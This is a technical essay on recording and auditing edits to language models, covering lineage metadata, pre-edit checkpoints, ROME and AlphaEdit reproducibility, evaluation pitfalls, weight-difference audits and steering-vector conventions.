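Hugging Face lets publishers tag a model with the name of its parent. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that 29.6% of models (568,496 of 1,922,385) had such a tag, and that 7.1% had a tag for their training data. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) found that fewer than 30% of about 1.5 million models named a parent. Some of the rest were trained from scratch and have no parent, and many are abandoned uploads, so the share is presumably higher among modified models that people use.

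A parent tag also has no field for the parent's revision, so even a correct tag points to whatever the parent's repository contains today. Each tag gives the type of change, such as fine-tuning (further training on new data), and the parent's identifier, which consists of the owner and the repository name. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used these tags to draw family trees from a collection of 1.86 million models.

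Modified models tend to have less documentation than their parent models. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent's model card, the page describing it, is on average about twice as long as its child's, and that about 30% of modified models have cards containing phrases such as "automatically generated". They found cards for 67% of all models. Horwitz and colleagues report that most models have none, but the 67% figure is probably better for 2025 because Laufer and colleagues retrieved the text of 1,247,149 cards.

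*When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 50 people who publish models and 95 who use them. Only 27.9% of publishers and 31.4% of users traced a model's ancestry beyond its immediate parent. When choosing a model, 48.8% of publishers and a quarter of users rated knowing the base model as critical. Fewer than one in ten of the people invited took part, and those who did may care more about documentation than average.

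Large organisations' models have similar gaps. *Model Maps* (2026) had to reconstruct the ancestry of 15 well-known model families from 13 organisations by hand, using technical reports.

An adapter is a small set of extra weights, trained to work with a particular base model and usually published without it. The configuration file written by PEFT, the most widely used adapter library, names the base model and has an optional field for its revision. If the publisher leaves that field blank, the software loads the base from "main". A change to the base repository can then alter both the control and the edited model, because the edited model takes most of its weights from the same repository. It is unclear how many publishers fill in the field, but if they behave like the application developers above, most do not.

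### When the edit started from something else

Suppose a public base model scores 40 on some test. A group fine-tunes it privately, which raises the score to 52, then edits the fine-tuned model, which lowers the score to 50. The group publishes only the edited model and names the public base as the source, since the edited model does descend from it. A reader who compares the two public models finds a gain of 10 points and credits it to the edit, because nobody outside the group can see the fine-tuned model that scored 52.

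More testing would not correct this mistake. The public comparison would still give +10 even if the scores were exact and the running conditions identical, and a larger set of questions would only make the reader more confident in a result with the wrong sign.

In the sum D = E + U + R + N, this example has U = 12 and E = −2, provided that the edit would also cost the public base 2 points. It might not. An outsider with the weight difference could add it to the public base and test the result. Suppose that model scored 44:

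| | Before the edit | After the edit | Effect of the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public base | 40 | 44 | +4 |
| Private fine-tune | 52 | 50 | −2 |

Both effects would be real. The edit might supply something that the base lacked and the fine-tuned model already had. Claims about the released model depend on the second row, while the first row shows whether the edit is useful to people who have the public base. Without the pre-edit checkpoint, the second row has no pre-edit score, and the reader can only compare 40 with 50 across the diagonal.

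An outsider can sometimes detect the hidden training step by checking whether more arrays differ from the public base than the group declared, as Syed did for the Qwen edit. This check fails if the hidden step changed only arrays that the edit also changed. It also fails if the declared change is training that alters every weight, as in many unlearning methods, because differences caused by the hidden step can then be mistaken for effects of the declared training.

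Modified models are sometimes modified again. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) estimates that 7% of Hugging Face downloads go to models at least two modifications away from their origin. That figure does not show how many of the intermediate models are public, but each extra modification adds one that may be unavailable.

The remedy is to publish the pre-edit checkpoint with its tensor hashes, even if the group considers it uninteresting. Publishing the edited weights with an exact weight difference also works, since anyone can use the two to undo the edit. If a group can't release either, it should at least report the checkpoint's score under the same conditions. Readers would have to trust the reported score of 52, but they would know that the edit didn't produce the gain.

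### Merges and compressed sources

A merged model combines the weights of two or more others, for example by averaging them. Horwitz and colleagues found merging to be about 35 times as common among language models as among vision models. The right control for an edit to a merged model is the merge before the edit, not any of its parents, so naming the parents correctly isn't enough. Suppose parents A and B score 45 and 48, their merge scores 53, and the edited merge scores 51. The edit appears to gain 6 points when compared with A and 3 when compared with B, but it lowers the merge's score by 2.

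An outsider could in principle rebuild the merge, but only from a recipe that includes the revision hash of each parent, the proportions, the merging method, and the number format at each stage. The number format matters because rounding before averaging can give different values from rounding afterwards. Publishing the merged weights is simpler. If storage is a problem, the publisher can instead release the recipe with the tensor hashes of the merge, so that anyone who follows the recipe can check whether they got the same arrays.

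Compressed models raise a different difficulty. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits by rounding it to one of a small number of levels. Let W be an original weight, q(W) its rounded value, and Δ the edit. An editor who starts from the compressed model and saves the result in 16-bit format publishes roughly q(W) + Δ. Subtracting the original weight gives

q(W) + Δ − W = Δ + (q(W) − W)

The second part is rounding error, which is present in almost every weight, including those the edit never touched, and can be larger than the edit. With levels 0.01 apart, a weight of 0.234 rounds to 0.23. Adding an edit of 0.003 to the rounded weight gives 0.233, which is lower than the original 0.234, so the comparison shows a decrease even though the edit increased the weight.

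If an edited model was made by expanding a compressed model to 16 bits, the right control is the same compressed model, expanded in the same way but not edited. If the editor compresses the model again after editing, the control needs the same final compression, using the same method and any sample text the method requires. The source model's name is especially unhelpful in these cases because people often use it for both the original and its compressed versions. The section on running conditions covers how number format affects scores.

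### Locking a run to known files

*Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) shows how to keep such records automatically. The experiments replay a training run with chosen examples left out and compare the result, bit for bit, with a separately run reference. A match means little if the two runs could have started from different files, so the experiments use what the paper calls artifact locks. Before a run, the code replaces each model name with a 40-character commit hash, hashes the prepared training data, and fetches third-party code at fixed commits. If anything has changed since the lock was made, the run stops.

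Each run then records its settings, the software environment, the graphics processor, and hashes of the resulting model and of the optimizer state, which is the set of running averages that the training algorithm keeps alongside the weights. Two checkpoints with equal weights but different optimizer states will diverge if training continues, so a pre-edit checkpoint needs both when the declared change is further training. To evaluate the Llama 3.2 1B models later, X rebuilt them from the released records and required the hashes to match before exporting them for testing. Checking the hashes before testing is worth copying because a score is only useful if it is clear which model produced it.

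X points out that hashes reveal changes only relative to a record the reader trusts, and that a dishonest operator could replace both a file and its recorded hash. Signatures address part of that problem. The locks also did not ensure that X measured everything it needed. The Llama experiment used TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors, but X kept no TOFU scores for the model from before it was fine-tuned on them, and the available reference model came from a different training run. X therefore makes no causal claim about what the models forgot. Others can still obtain the missing scores by running the starting model, because its revision is on record.

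A group that doesn't need a private checkpoint can avoid the problem by starting from a public one. On 30 November 2026, the research institute Ai2 released Olmicro, a suite of five language models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, along with code, logs and checkpoints from throughout training. An experimenter can modify one of these checkpoints and state exactly which one they used. Others can then use the original checkpoint as the control without waiting for the experimenter to release it.

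Source hashes matter even more when a release contains only the changed arrays and users must download the rest. For each changed array, the publisher should record the tensor hash of the original and the rule for converting between layouts, so that the loading code can check the user's copy before changing anything. Without this check, the code may apply the changes to a slightly different base model without raising an error, if the shapes match.

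### Inferring ancestry from the weights

Often the records are missing and an outsider has only the weights. If the edit was small, exact comparison is the first thing to try. An outsider can hash the tensors in the edited model and in every available revision of the suspected source, then count the matches. If 300 of 302 tensors match one revision exactly, the match is not a coincidence, and the other two tensors are the place to look for the edit. Several revisions may match equally well if they differ only in files other than the weights.

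Fine-tuning leaves few exact matches between weights, so the comparison has to be statistical. Two models from the same family usually have similar weights, but models of the same design may resemble each other for other reasons, so judging their similarity requires a baseline, which the network's structure provides. Horwitz and colleagues explain that the hidden units inside an MLP can be reordered without changing what the network computes, as long as all of a unit's weights move together. For example, the 3,584 units in the Qwen model's MLP have no natural order.

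Training from a random start settles on an arbitrary order, and fine-tuning generally preserves it. If two models come from independent starts, unit 17 in one should therefore be no more like unit 17 in the other than like any other unit. This gives a test. Measure how similar the units are when matched by position, then shuffle one model's units many times and measure again. The p-value is

p = (1 + b) / (1 + n)

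where n is the number of shuffles and b is the number that gave a similarity at least as high as the original order. If none of 999 shuffles does as well, p is 0.001. The result is strong evidence that the two models do not have independent origins, and nobody needs the training records to obtain it.

The test is much weaker as evidence of parentage. Two models fine-tuned from the same base will also pass, as will a grandparent and grandchild, so the test can't show which model came first or how many steps separate them. Laufer and colleagues cite research in which ancestors tended to have larger weights overall than their descendants, but that tendency isn't reliable enough to identify the parent in a particular pair. When they compared the metadata of related models, two fine-tuned versions of one parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent, so picking the model with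 the most similar description would often produce a sibling.

Failing the test doesn't prove independence either. Someone could hide a model's origin by shuffling its units, which doesn't change its behaviour but destroys the match by position. An investigator can try to restore the order by pairing similar units, but the pairing itself creates similarity, so the simple p-value is no longer valid. A model trained to imitate another's answers may also derive much of its behaviour from that model without sharing any weights. Horwitz and colleagues acknowledge that current methods of inferring a model's properties from its weights can't handle many of the tasks, or the scale, needed to map real public models.

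In the 40/52/50 example, a lineage test would almost certainly link the public base to the released edit. That link would be correct and would rule out an unrelated source, but the test can't reconstruct the unpublished checkpoint, so the reader would still credit the edit with 10 points.

Horwitz and colleagues estimate a model's missing score by averaging the scores of its nearest relatives in the family tree. They tried this on 17,500 relatives of Mistral-7B, only 300 of which had a score on the test in question, and found that it predicted accuracy surprisingly well. The method may be good enough for choosing a model to download, but it is a poor substitute for a control. It relies on close relatives scoring alike, and studying an edit requires measuring how much two very close relatives differ.

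## Recording a weight edit: layers, code and the weight difference

Hugging Face hosts a copy of GPT-2 XL, OpenAI's 1.5-billion-parameter model, edited to place the Louvre in Rome. The model card, by the user jas-ho, names the source model, links to a ROME notebook and reproduces the exact edit request. But it omits the layer, the settings and any hash, and it links to the notebook's "main" branch instead of a fixed commit. A reader who tried to repeat the edit could easily get different weights. ROME involves many choices that the name alone doesn't specify, and researchers have used the name for more than one formula.

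### Deriving the update

Let W₀ be the MLP matrix that ROME edits, the columns of K its input vectors (keys) and the columns of V the outputs (values) that belong to them. The derivation assumes that training has made W₀K as close as possible to V in the least-squares sense, which means

W₀KKᵀ = VKᵀ

The edit needs a new matrix W that fits the old pairs as well as possible but returns exactly v for the new key k. Minimising under a constraint of this kind adds one term, with an unknown vector Λ:

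WKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λkᵀ

Now write C for KKᵀ and Δ for W − W₀. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives ΔC = Λkᵀ, so Δ = ΛkᵀC⁻¹. The condition Wk = v then requires Λ(kᵀC⁻¹k) = v − W₀k, and the update is

Δ = (v − W₀k)kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The column v − W₀k is the difference between the new output and the old output for the input k. The row kᵀC⁻¹ determines how much of that column the edit adds to the output for each input, and the denominator is a single number that makes the amount exactly 1 for k. Every row of Δ is a multiple of the same row vector, so Δ has rank 1. In GPT-2 XL, W₀ has 1,600 rows and 6,400 columns, so writing one fact can change 10.24 million weights, far more than the Qwen edit did. The change can still be described with 8,000 numbers, 1,600 for the column and 6,400 for the row.

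The three ingredients depend on different data. The editor reads k inside the MLP at the subject's last token and averages it over the random openings. The search for v uses the prompt and the new answer, and a second term in its objective keeps the model's predictions after "[subject] is a" close to the original ones. C should describe all the keys already in use, which nobody knows, so the Wikipedia sample stands in for them. Meng and colleagues give these details for GPT-2 XL:

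| Choice | What the paper gives |
|---|---|
| Layer | 18 |
| Random openings for k | 50, of 2 to 10 tokens (main text); 20, of 5 or 10 tokens (appendix) |
| Text for C | 100,000 vectors from random Wikipedia articles, snapshot of 1 May 2020 |
| Search for v | Adam optimiser, learning rate 0.5, at most 20 steps |
| Weight of the second term | 100 |

The main text and the appendix describe the openings differently. Following one rather than the other would change the exact weights but make little difference to the average result, because using 60 openings instead of 20 left the overall score at 89.2, and using none lowered it only to 86.1.

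### When the code differs from the formula

People who wrote many ROME edits into one model, one after another, found that it could collapse suddenly. After a single unlucky edit the model would repeat one word, fail at unrelated tasks and stop accepting new edits. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, looked for the cause in the method's objective, found nothing wrong there, and then turned to the released code. The formula uses the same k throughout. The code used the averaged key k in some places and in others k₀, the key from the bare prompt with no opening in front:

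Δ = (v − W₀k₀)kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k₀)

The correct denominator, kᵀC⁻¹k, is always positive because C is a covariance matrix, but the mixed one can take any value, including one close to zero. For example, if C is the identity matrix, k = (3, 1) and k₀ = (−0.3, 1), the correct denominator is 9 + 1 = 10 and the mixed one is −0.9 + 1 = 0.1, which makes the update roughly 100 times too large.

The faulty edit still passes the most obvious test, which probably helped the error persist for so long. Multiplying the edited matrix by k₀ gives exactly v, so the bare prompt produces the new fact, but the edit also changes the matrix's output for many other inputs by a very large amount. Gupta and colleagues compared three versions on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, using 5,000 false facts from the CounterFact dataset. Their score combines success on the edited prompt, success on paraphrases and preservation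 of neighbouring facts.

| Score after 5,000 edits | Released code | k throughout | k₀ throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each edit made to a fresh copy | 89.32 | 92.22 | 91.42 |
| All edits made to one model in sequence | 57.53 | 80.20 | 75.64 |

Both consistent versions perform much better on sequential edits, so the problem came from mixing keys rather than from the choice of key. On single edits to GPT-2 XL, the released code scored slightly higher than the corrected code (89.35 against 89.18), so someone who tested only single edits would have had little reason to suspect a fault.

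Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) independently found the same inconsistency in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* and explained why only some facts trigger it. On GPT-2 XL, the denominator averaged 0.04 for edits that caused collapse and 9.60 for ordinary ones. In nearly all the harmful cases, the subject was a single token and the first in the prompt. The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, and in these models its internal vector is quite unlike that of the same word later in a text. Adding text before the prompt moves the subject out of first position, so k and k₀ end up far apart. A special token before every input protects Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral, which also collapsed when the researchers removed it.

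With consistent keys, the worst perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text) on GPT-2 XL fell from about 26,000 to 71, close to the unedited model's 69. But only 5% of the edits in the formerly harmful cases now took effect. That figure rose to 100% when the test prompts also had an opening in front. So whether such an edit works depends on the code, the tokenizer and the test prompt.

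Other software then adopted the correction. The maintainers of EasyEdit, a popular editing toolkit, agreed to add it in a GitHub thread, *Incorporating Corrected Implementation of ROME in EasyEdit*. Results labelled "ROME" may now come from either version, and descriptions of the method also vary. One 2026 paper prints the formula without C, which would still store the new fact but would no longer protect the old pairs. The Louvre model's card links to the original repository, so the edit probably used mixed keys. "The Louvre" is longer than one token, which suggests that the model avoided the collapse. A commit hash for the code would have shown which keys the edit used.

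Fine-tuning, the usual baseline in editing papers, had a comparable problem. The common implementation trained on each fact until the model had learned it, then moved on without returning to it, so later facts overwrote earlier ones. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, changed only the training order, passing through the whole set of facts repeatedly. On Llama 3 8B, this raised the success rate of the FT-M variant from 75.3% to 99.7% and that of AdaLoRA from 3.8% to 90.5%. Two other variants barely improved, so the order was not their only weakness. Papers that reported beating "fine-tuning" may therefore have beaten only this version of it. A release should include the code for the comparison method as well as the code for the edit.

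### Which layer, and how the editor chose it

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose the layer that ROME edits. They added noise to the subject's tokens until the model no longer gave the right answer, restored the clean activations in one place, and measured how much the right answer's probability recovered. Recovery was strong in the MLPs of the middle layers, which suggested that facts are stored there and should be edited there.

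Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the second half of that reasoning. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly, edited each at nine layers, and compared each edit's success with the tracing result for the same fact and layer. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, while tracing explained 1.6%. Using both raised the total only to 94.8%. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit.

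ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so the 94.7% does not mean that ROME needs exactly the right layer. Most of that variance probably comes from failures at the last layer. The result about tracing is more robust. Hase and colleagues repeated the comparison with other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing a fact, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variance. A successful edit at a layer is therefore poor evidence that the model stored the fact there.

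The choice of layer matters more for side effects than for whether the model can take up the new facts. In the fine-tuning study, Yang and colleagues tried 160 locations in Llama 3 8B and found that nearly all of them could take up the facts. Success on paraphrases peaked in the early layers, while general abilities held up better after edits to later ones. The layer they chose differed between models, so a reader can't infer the layer for one model from the layer for another. They chose the second MLP matrix of layer 22 in Llama 3 8B, the same matrix of layer 6 in Qwen2.5-7B, and the whole of layer 23 in Mistral-7B.

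The alternative to tracing is to try every layer and keep the best, as Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) did with the corrected ROME in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*. On WikiBio, a set of biographical facts, the best single layer of GPT-2 XL reached 82.6% success, compared with 68.9% for the tracing baseline. They picked that layer using the test facts themselves, which favours it. They also showed that a layer picked on a separate dataset usually does nearly as well, and picking it that way is safer for a release.

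Choosing which layer to edit by its test-set score can produce an apparent gain even when no layer is better than another. Suppose an edit to GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, has an expected accuracy of 50% at every layer, and someone tries all of them on a 400-question test. If the chance errors were independent, the best layer would score about 55.6% by luck. Because all the layers are tested on the same questions, their errors are correlated and the real bias is smaller, but still present.

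Tracing is sometimes a good guide to where to edit. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that in LLaDA, which fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right, the results of tracing and trial edits varied across layers in almost the same way (a correlation of 0.98). Even so, the researchers chose where to edit by measuring the edits directly. A release can use either method if the publisher names the edited layers and says how it chose them and what data it used to do so.

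Layer numbers can also be ambiguous. For GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues report editing layer 18, while Yang and colleagues, in their collapse study, number the edited layer 17. For GPT-J, Meng and Sen Sharma (2023), in *Mass Editing Memory in a Transformer*, list layers 3 to 8 for MEMIT, a method that extends ROME to many facts at once, while Hase and colleagues list 4 to 9. Most likely some count from 0 and others from 1. A publisher can avoid the confusion by giving the edited array's full name in the weight file, such as h.17.mlp.c_proj.weight.

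### The AlphaEdit reproduction

Releasing the code and settings does make editing results easier to check. AlphaEdit, a method from 2025, is meant to let people make thousands of edits without disturbing what a model already knows. Let K₀ contain keys sampled from the knowledge to preserve, and let P be a matrix chosen so that PK₀ = 0. AlphaEdit allows only updates of the form AP, where it fits A to the new facts. Then

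(W + AP)K₀ = WK₀ + A(PK₀) = WK₀

and the outputs for the sampled keys stay the same however large the update is. The guarantee covers only those keys. It is also approximate in practice, because the code has to treat some very small numbers as zero when it computes P. The sample and the cut-off are therefore part of the edit.

In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) ran the official code with only the changes needed to install it, and made 2,000 edits to each of the three original models. In the table, efficacy is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. Consistency measures how well longer generated texts agree with the new fact.

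| CounterFact, 2,000 edits | Llama 3 8B | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy, original paper | 98.90 | 99.50 | 99.75 |
| Efficacy, reproduction | 99.25 | 99.50 | 99.80 |
| Consistency, original paper | 32.40 | 39.38 | 42.08 |
| Consistency, reproduction | 3.44 | 2.57 | 15.44 |
| Consistency before editing, reproduction | 3.55 | 2.89 | 14.90 |

The scores for efficacy, paraphrases and neighbouring facts almost exactly matched those in the original paper, but the scores based on generated text were lower. Fluency, which measures how varied the text is, was 8–15% lower. Suresh and Hariharan describe consistency as 3 to 10 times lower, although their figures for GPT-2 XL give a factor of 15.

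The last row is the most informative because the unedited models scored about as low as the edited ones, which editing can't explain. Suresh and Hariharan suspect a function called generate_fast(), which processes prompts in batches and may misalign the longer ones. When they replaced it with standard generation, the unedited models' scores moved towards the published values, but the edited models' scores stayed low and their text remained incoherent. This suggests both a fault in the measurement and real damage that the probability-based scores miss, but they could not separate the two.

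On newer models, efficacy ranged from 99.8% on Qwen2.5-3B and 97.5% on Llama 3.2 3B to 48.9% on Phi-3 and 45.3% on Gemma 2 2B. AlphaEdit plausibly failed on Gemma 2 because that model rescales the output of each MLP before adding it to the residual stream, so a weight change no longer adds to the stream as simply as the method assumes. The Phi-3 result is harder to interpret. Even before editing, the model gave "Paris" and "Berlin" about the same probability as completions, which would be strange for a working copy of Phi-3. The model may have been loaded or tested incorrectly.

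The original paper stopped at 3,000 edits, but Suresh and Hariharan went on to 10,000. At 5,000 edits, efficacy on all four models they tested had fallen to 48–49%, about what guessing between two answers would give. At 10,000, it had recovered to 97.8% on GPT-J and 69.4% on Llama 3 8B, but was still near 48% on the other two. It is odd for a model to lose thousands of edits and later regain them, and Suresh and Hariharan say the recovery may be an artefact of the evaluation. Releasing the weights saved at 5,000 and 10,000 edits would let others check. Llama 3 8B's general knowledge did not recover, and its score on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1.

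### One edit, five scores

How a model's answers are scored can change an editing result more than the choice of editing method does. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, collected 19,249 questions from ordinary question-answering datasets and edited Llama 2 7B to correct the ones it had got wrong. Averaged over six editing methods, the edited models answered 38.5% of them correctly. One method scored 1.2%, which lowers the average, but the best reached only 61.1%. The scoring that editing papers commonly use gives about 96%, including on these new questions, so they are not much harder than the usual ones.

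That scoring relies on teacher forcing. As *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains, the evaluator appends the correct answer to the question and runs the model once, so the model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens. If the answer has three tokens and the model gets the first one wrong, it still receives the correct first token and may well predict the other two. It then gets two thirds of the credit for an answer it would never have produced on its own. The test also stops at the end of the correct answer, so it misses anything the model would have added. For example, one edited model, asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, correctly named Röntgen and then kept repeating the name.

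Yang and colleagues changed these conditions one at a time on Llama 3 8B. Their results can be arranged in rows, with each row keeping the changes from the rows above it. The WISE method stores new facts in a separate memory.

| Test conditions | FT-M | ROME | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual editing test | 100.0% | 98.5% | 90.8% |
| Instructions placed before the question | 93.7% | 93.0% | 83.8% |
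| Model continues from its own tokens | 80.0% | 85.1% | 59.2% |
| An AI judge marks the whole answer | 75.1% | 78.3% | 48.2% |
| Model decides when to stop | 52.8% | 55.6% | 10.8% |

Every row uses the same editing methods. Letting the model end its own output causes the largest drop when the changes are made in this order, though the size of each drop depends on the changes made before it.

The study also tested sequences of edits. After 1,000 edits, the six methods averaged 9.3%, and the corrected version of ROME scored 0.1%. Yet Gupta and colleagues found that the corrected ROME still scored 80.20 after 5,000 edits. The two experiments used different models, facts and scoring. Gupta and colleagues counted an edit as successful if the new answer was more probable than the old one, even if the model would have generated something else. With the edited weights from both experiments, an outsider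 could apply both scoring methods and see how much of the gap remains.

### Auditing a weight difference

An outsider who has the pre-edit checkpoint and the edited weights can check what the editor changed without repeating the edit.

1. Confirm the tensor hashes of both models and pair up their arrays by name and shape. Undo any declared conversion first, since some software stores GPT-2's MLP matrices transposed.
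2. Convert both models to 32-bit numbers and subtract. Include the small arrays, such as biases and normalisation weights, because an undeclared change there is easy to overlook.
3. List every array with a nonzero difference and count the changed values in each. Compare the list with the layers in the declaration, and check whether the publisher counts from 0 or 1.
4. For each changed array, compute ‖Δ‖ / ‖W₀‖, where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Gupta and colleagues found that the edits which broke a model had unusually large norms, so a high ratio is a warning even before anyone runs the model.
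5. Find the rank of each difference with a singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into rank-one pieces ordered by size. Compare the number of sizeable pieces with what the declared method should produce.

| Declared edit | Arrays that should differ | Expected rank of each difference |
|---|---|---|
| One fact with ROME | 1 | 1 |
| One fact with MEMIT on GPT-J | 6 | 1 |
| The Qwen edit | 2 | 1 |
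| 100 facts with ROME, in sequence | 1 | At most 100 |
| Fine-tuning one whole matrix | 1 | Usually full |

When weights are rounded to 16 bits, the weight difference from a rank-one edit has one large component and many tiny ones. To check for a second edit among the tiny components, the auditor can subtract the large one and inspect the remaining values. If the editor rounded only once, few of these should exceed half the gap between neighbouring stored values. For bf16 weights near 0.02, that limit is about 0.00006, so rounding alone would not explain a remaining value of 0.001.

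A publisher can make the check stricter by releasing the column and the row that make up Δ, in 32-bit precision. The auditor multiplies them, adds the result to W₀, rounds the sum, and compares it with the published weights value by value. If the publisher also releases the averaged key k, the bare key k₀ and v, the auditor can also tell which version of ROME produced the weights. Apart from rounding, the edited matrix maps k to v if the editor used the corrected code, and k₀ to v if the editor used the original.

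Many small models have tied weights, meaning they use a single array both to turn tokens into vectors at the start and to turn the final vector into predictions at the end. Some files contain one copy of this array and others contain two, so an auditor comparing files may find an array missing, or find two changes where the editor made one. If the weights are tied, an edit declared as a change to the output matrix also alters the vectors that enter the first layer. The editor should state in the declaration whether the weights are tied.

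### What the weight difference cannot show

A clean audit supports the claim that the editor changed only the declared arrays, but it provides much less evidence about where the change came from. Edited weights can sometimes leak the edited fact, but nobody can work back from Δ to the texts behind k or the Wikipedia articles behind C, because many sets of openings have nearly the same average. Δ also doesn't show whether the editor tuned the settings on the test questions.

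A weight difference records less about a long sequence of edits than about a single edit. The difference between the first and last checkpoints is the sum of all the updates, so it doesn't preserve their order, even though each update depended on the matrix left by the previous one. Its rank also stops being useful. In GPT-J, the second MLP matrix has 4,096 rows, so the rank of any difference is at most 4,096, even after 5,000 edits. For a sequence, the publisher should release the ordered list of requests and some intermediate checkpoints.

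The audit also can't show how many attempts the editor discarded. A rank-one change to one layer looks the same whether the editor tried only that layer or tried all 48 and kept the best. Readers can judge how much of the published gain may come from this selection only if the release includes a log of every candidate, with its score and the questions used to compare them.

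## Recording a steering intervention

The audit above can't check a steered model, because steering leaves the source model's weight files unchanged. An outsider has to rely on the published vector and the instructions for adding it. The instructions have to be exact, because two people can add the same vector to the same model at the same stated strength and still run different experiments.

### From contrasting prompts to a vector

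Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, uses a common recipe called contrastive activation addition. It starts from questions with two possible answers, one of which shows the behaviour of interest. For short-sightedness, one question offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. Braun makes two copies of each question, one ending with the letter of the short-sighted answer and the other with the letter of the patient answer. The chat version of Llama 2 7B reads both, and code records the residual stream after layer 13 at the answer letter. If a⁺ᵢ and a⁻ᵢ are the two recorded vectors for question i, the steering vector is

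v = (1/n) Σᵢ (a⁺ᵢ − a⁻ᵢ)

To steer the model, code changes the residual stream h at the chosen layer and token positions:

h → h + αv

A positive α pushes towards the behaviour and a negative α pushes away from it. Braun uses 250 questions per vector. For most of the 36 behaviours tested, a vector from 150 questions had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one from 500. The 150 questions came from the same 500, so vectors from two independent samples would probably be somewhat less similar.

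### Where and how the vector goes in

"Layer 13" is ambiguous for steering too. In Hugging Face's Transformers library, the list of hidden states begins with the token vectors that enter the first layer, so item 13 is the output of the block named model.layers.12. Someone who reads the vector from item 13 and adds it after model.layers.13 has applied it one layer too late. Giving the full name prevents this, as it does for an edited array.

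Where v is added within the layer also matters. In most models, adding v to the MLP output has the same effect as adding it to the output of the whole layer, because the layer adds the MLP output to the residual stream unchanged. Gemma 2 rescales the MLP output first, so the two give different results. Adding v at the start of a layer also changes the inputs to that layer's attention and MLP.

Experimenters also apply steering vectors at different token positions. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) added the vector only at the last token. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) added it at every token the model generated but not in the prompt. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) intervened at every token, including the marker that opens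 the text. These choices can affect a long answer very differently, because later tokens depend on earlier ones that the vector has already shifted.

| Study | Model | Layer | Positions | v scaled to length 1 | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Llama 2 7B Chat | 13 | Last token | No | −1.5 to 1.5 |
| Braun | Llama 2 7B Chat | 13 | Each generation step | No | Usually 1 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Gemma 3 12B | 3 to 41, depending on the test | Generated tokens | Yes | 2.5, 5 and 7.5 |
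| Jørgensen and Hansen | Gemma 2 9B | 17 and 32 | All tokens | Different operation | 100 to 575 |

The last row has such large numbers because α means something else there. Jørgensen and Hansen steer with features from a sparse autoencoder, and set a feature's value to α instead of adding a multiple of its direction. If d is the feature's direction and z its current value, their formulas reduce to

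h → h + (α − z)d

A token where the feature already has the value α gets no steering. If a release gives only "strength 100", the reader can't tell which operation to use.

Rounding in a low-precision number format can also weaken the steering, just as it left some of the Qwen edit's weights unchanged. If an entry of h is 8 and the matching entry of αv is 0.03, their sum is still 8 in bf16 but about 8.03 in 32-bit arithmetic.

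### The same α as different doses

Some experimenters add v as computed, and others first divide it by its length, ‖v‖. Suppose two behaviours have two questions each, and every difference a⁺ − a⁻ has length 5. The two differences are identical for behaviour A and partly cancel for behaviour B.

| | Differences | v | ‖v‖ | Push at α = 2, v as computed | Push at α = 2, v scaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
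| Behaviour A | (3, 4) and (3, 4) | (3, 4) | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| Behaviour B | (3, 4) and (3, −4) | (3, 0) | 3 | 6 | 2 |

A reader who guesses wrongly about the scaling will get the steering strength for behaviour A wrong by a factor of five. Without scaling, the same α also produces a stronger intervention for A than for B.

Real vectors differ in this way. Braun found that the individual differences were on average about twice as long as v for the behaviours that steered best, and more than four times as long for those that steered worst. At α = 1, the least steerable behaviours therefore received a weaker push, which may partly explain their smaller average effect. This is less convincing as an explanation for examples that moved the wrong way, since a weak push in the right direction should still help a little.

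Scaling v to length 1 makes the pushes equal in absolute size but not relative to h. A push of length 5 is 10% of the length of a residual stream of length 50 but only 1% of one of length 500, and the stream usually gets longer in later layers. The publisher should therefore report α, the length of αv, and the typical length of h at that layer.

### Examples that move the wrong way

In 2024, Tan and colleagues built steering vectors for 40 datasets on two chat models and measured the gap between the logits (raw scores) the model gave the two answers to each question. For several datasets, steering moved this gap in the wrong direction on nearly half the questions. The effect also depended on irrelevant details, such as whether the desired answer was labelled A or B, even though the researchers had balanced the labels when building the vectors. Some vectors worked less well after reasonable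 changes to the prompt.

Braun repeated the Llama experiments on 36 of these behaviours, with 500 test questions each, and looked for the cause. Steering moved about a third of the questions the wrong way, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour. Any narrowing of the gap counts as a reversal, even a fall from 4.0 to 3.9 that leaves the model's answer unchanged, so these figures don't measure how many answers became worse.

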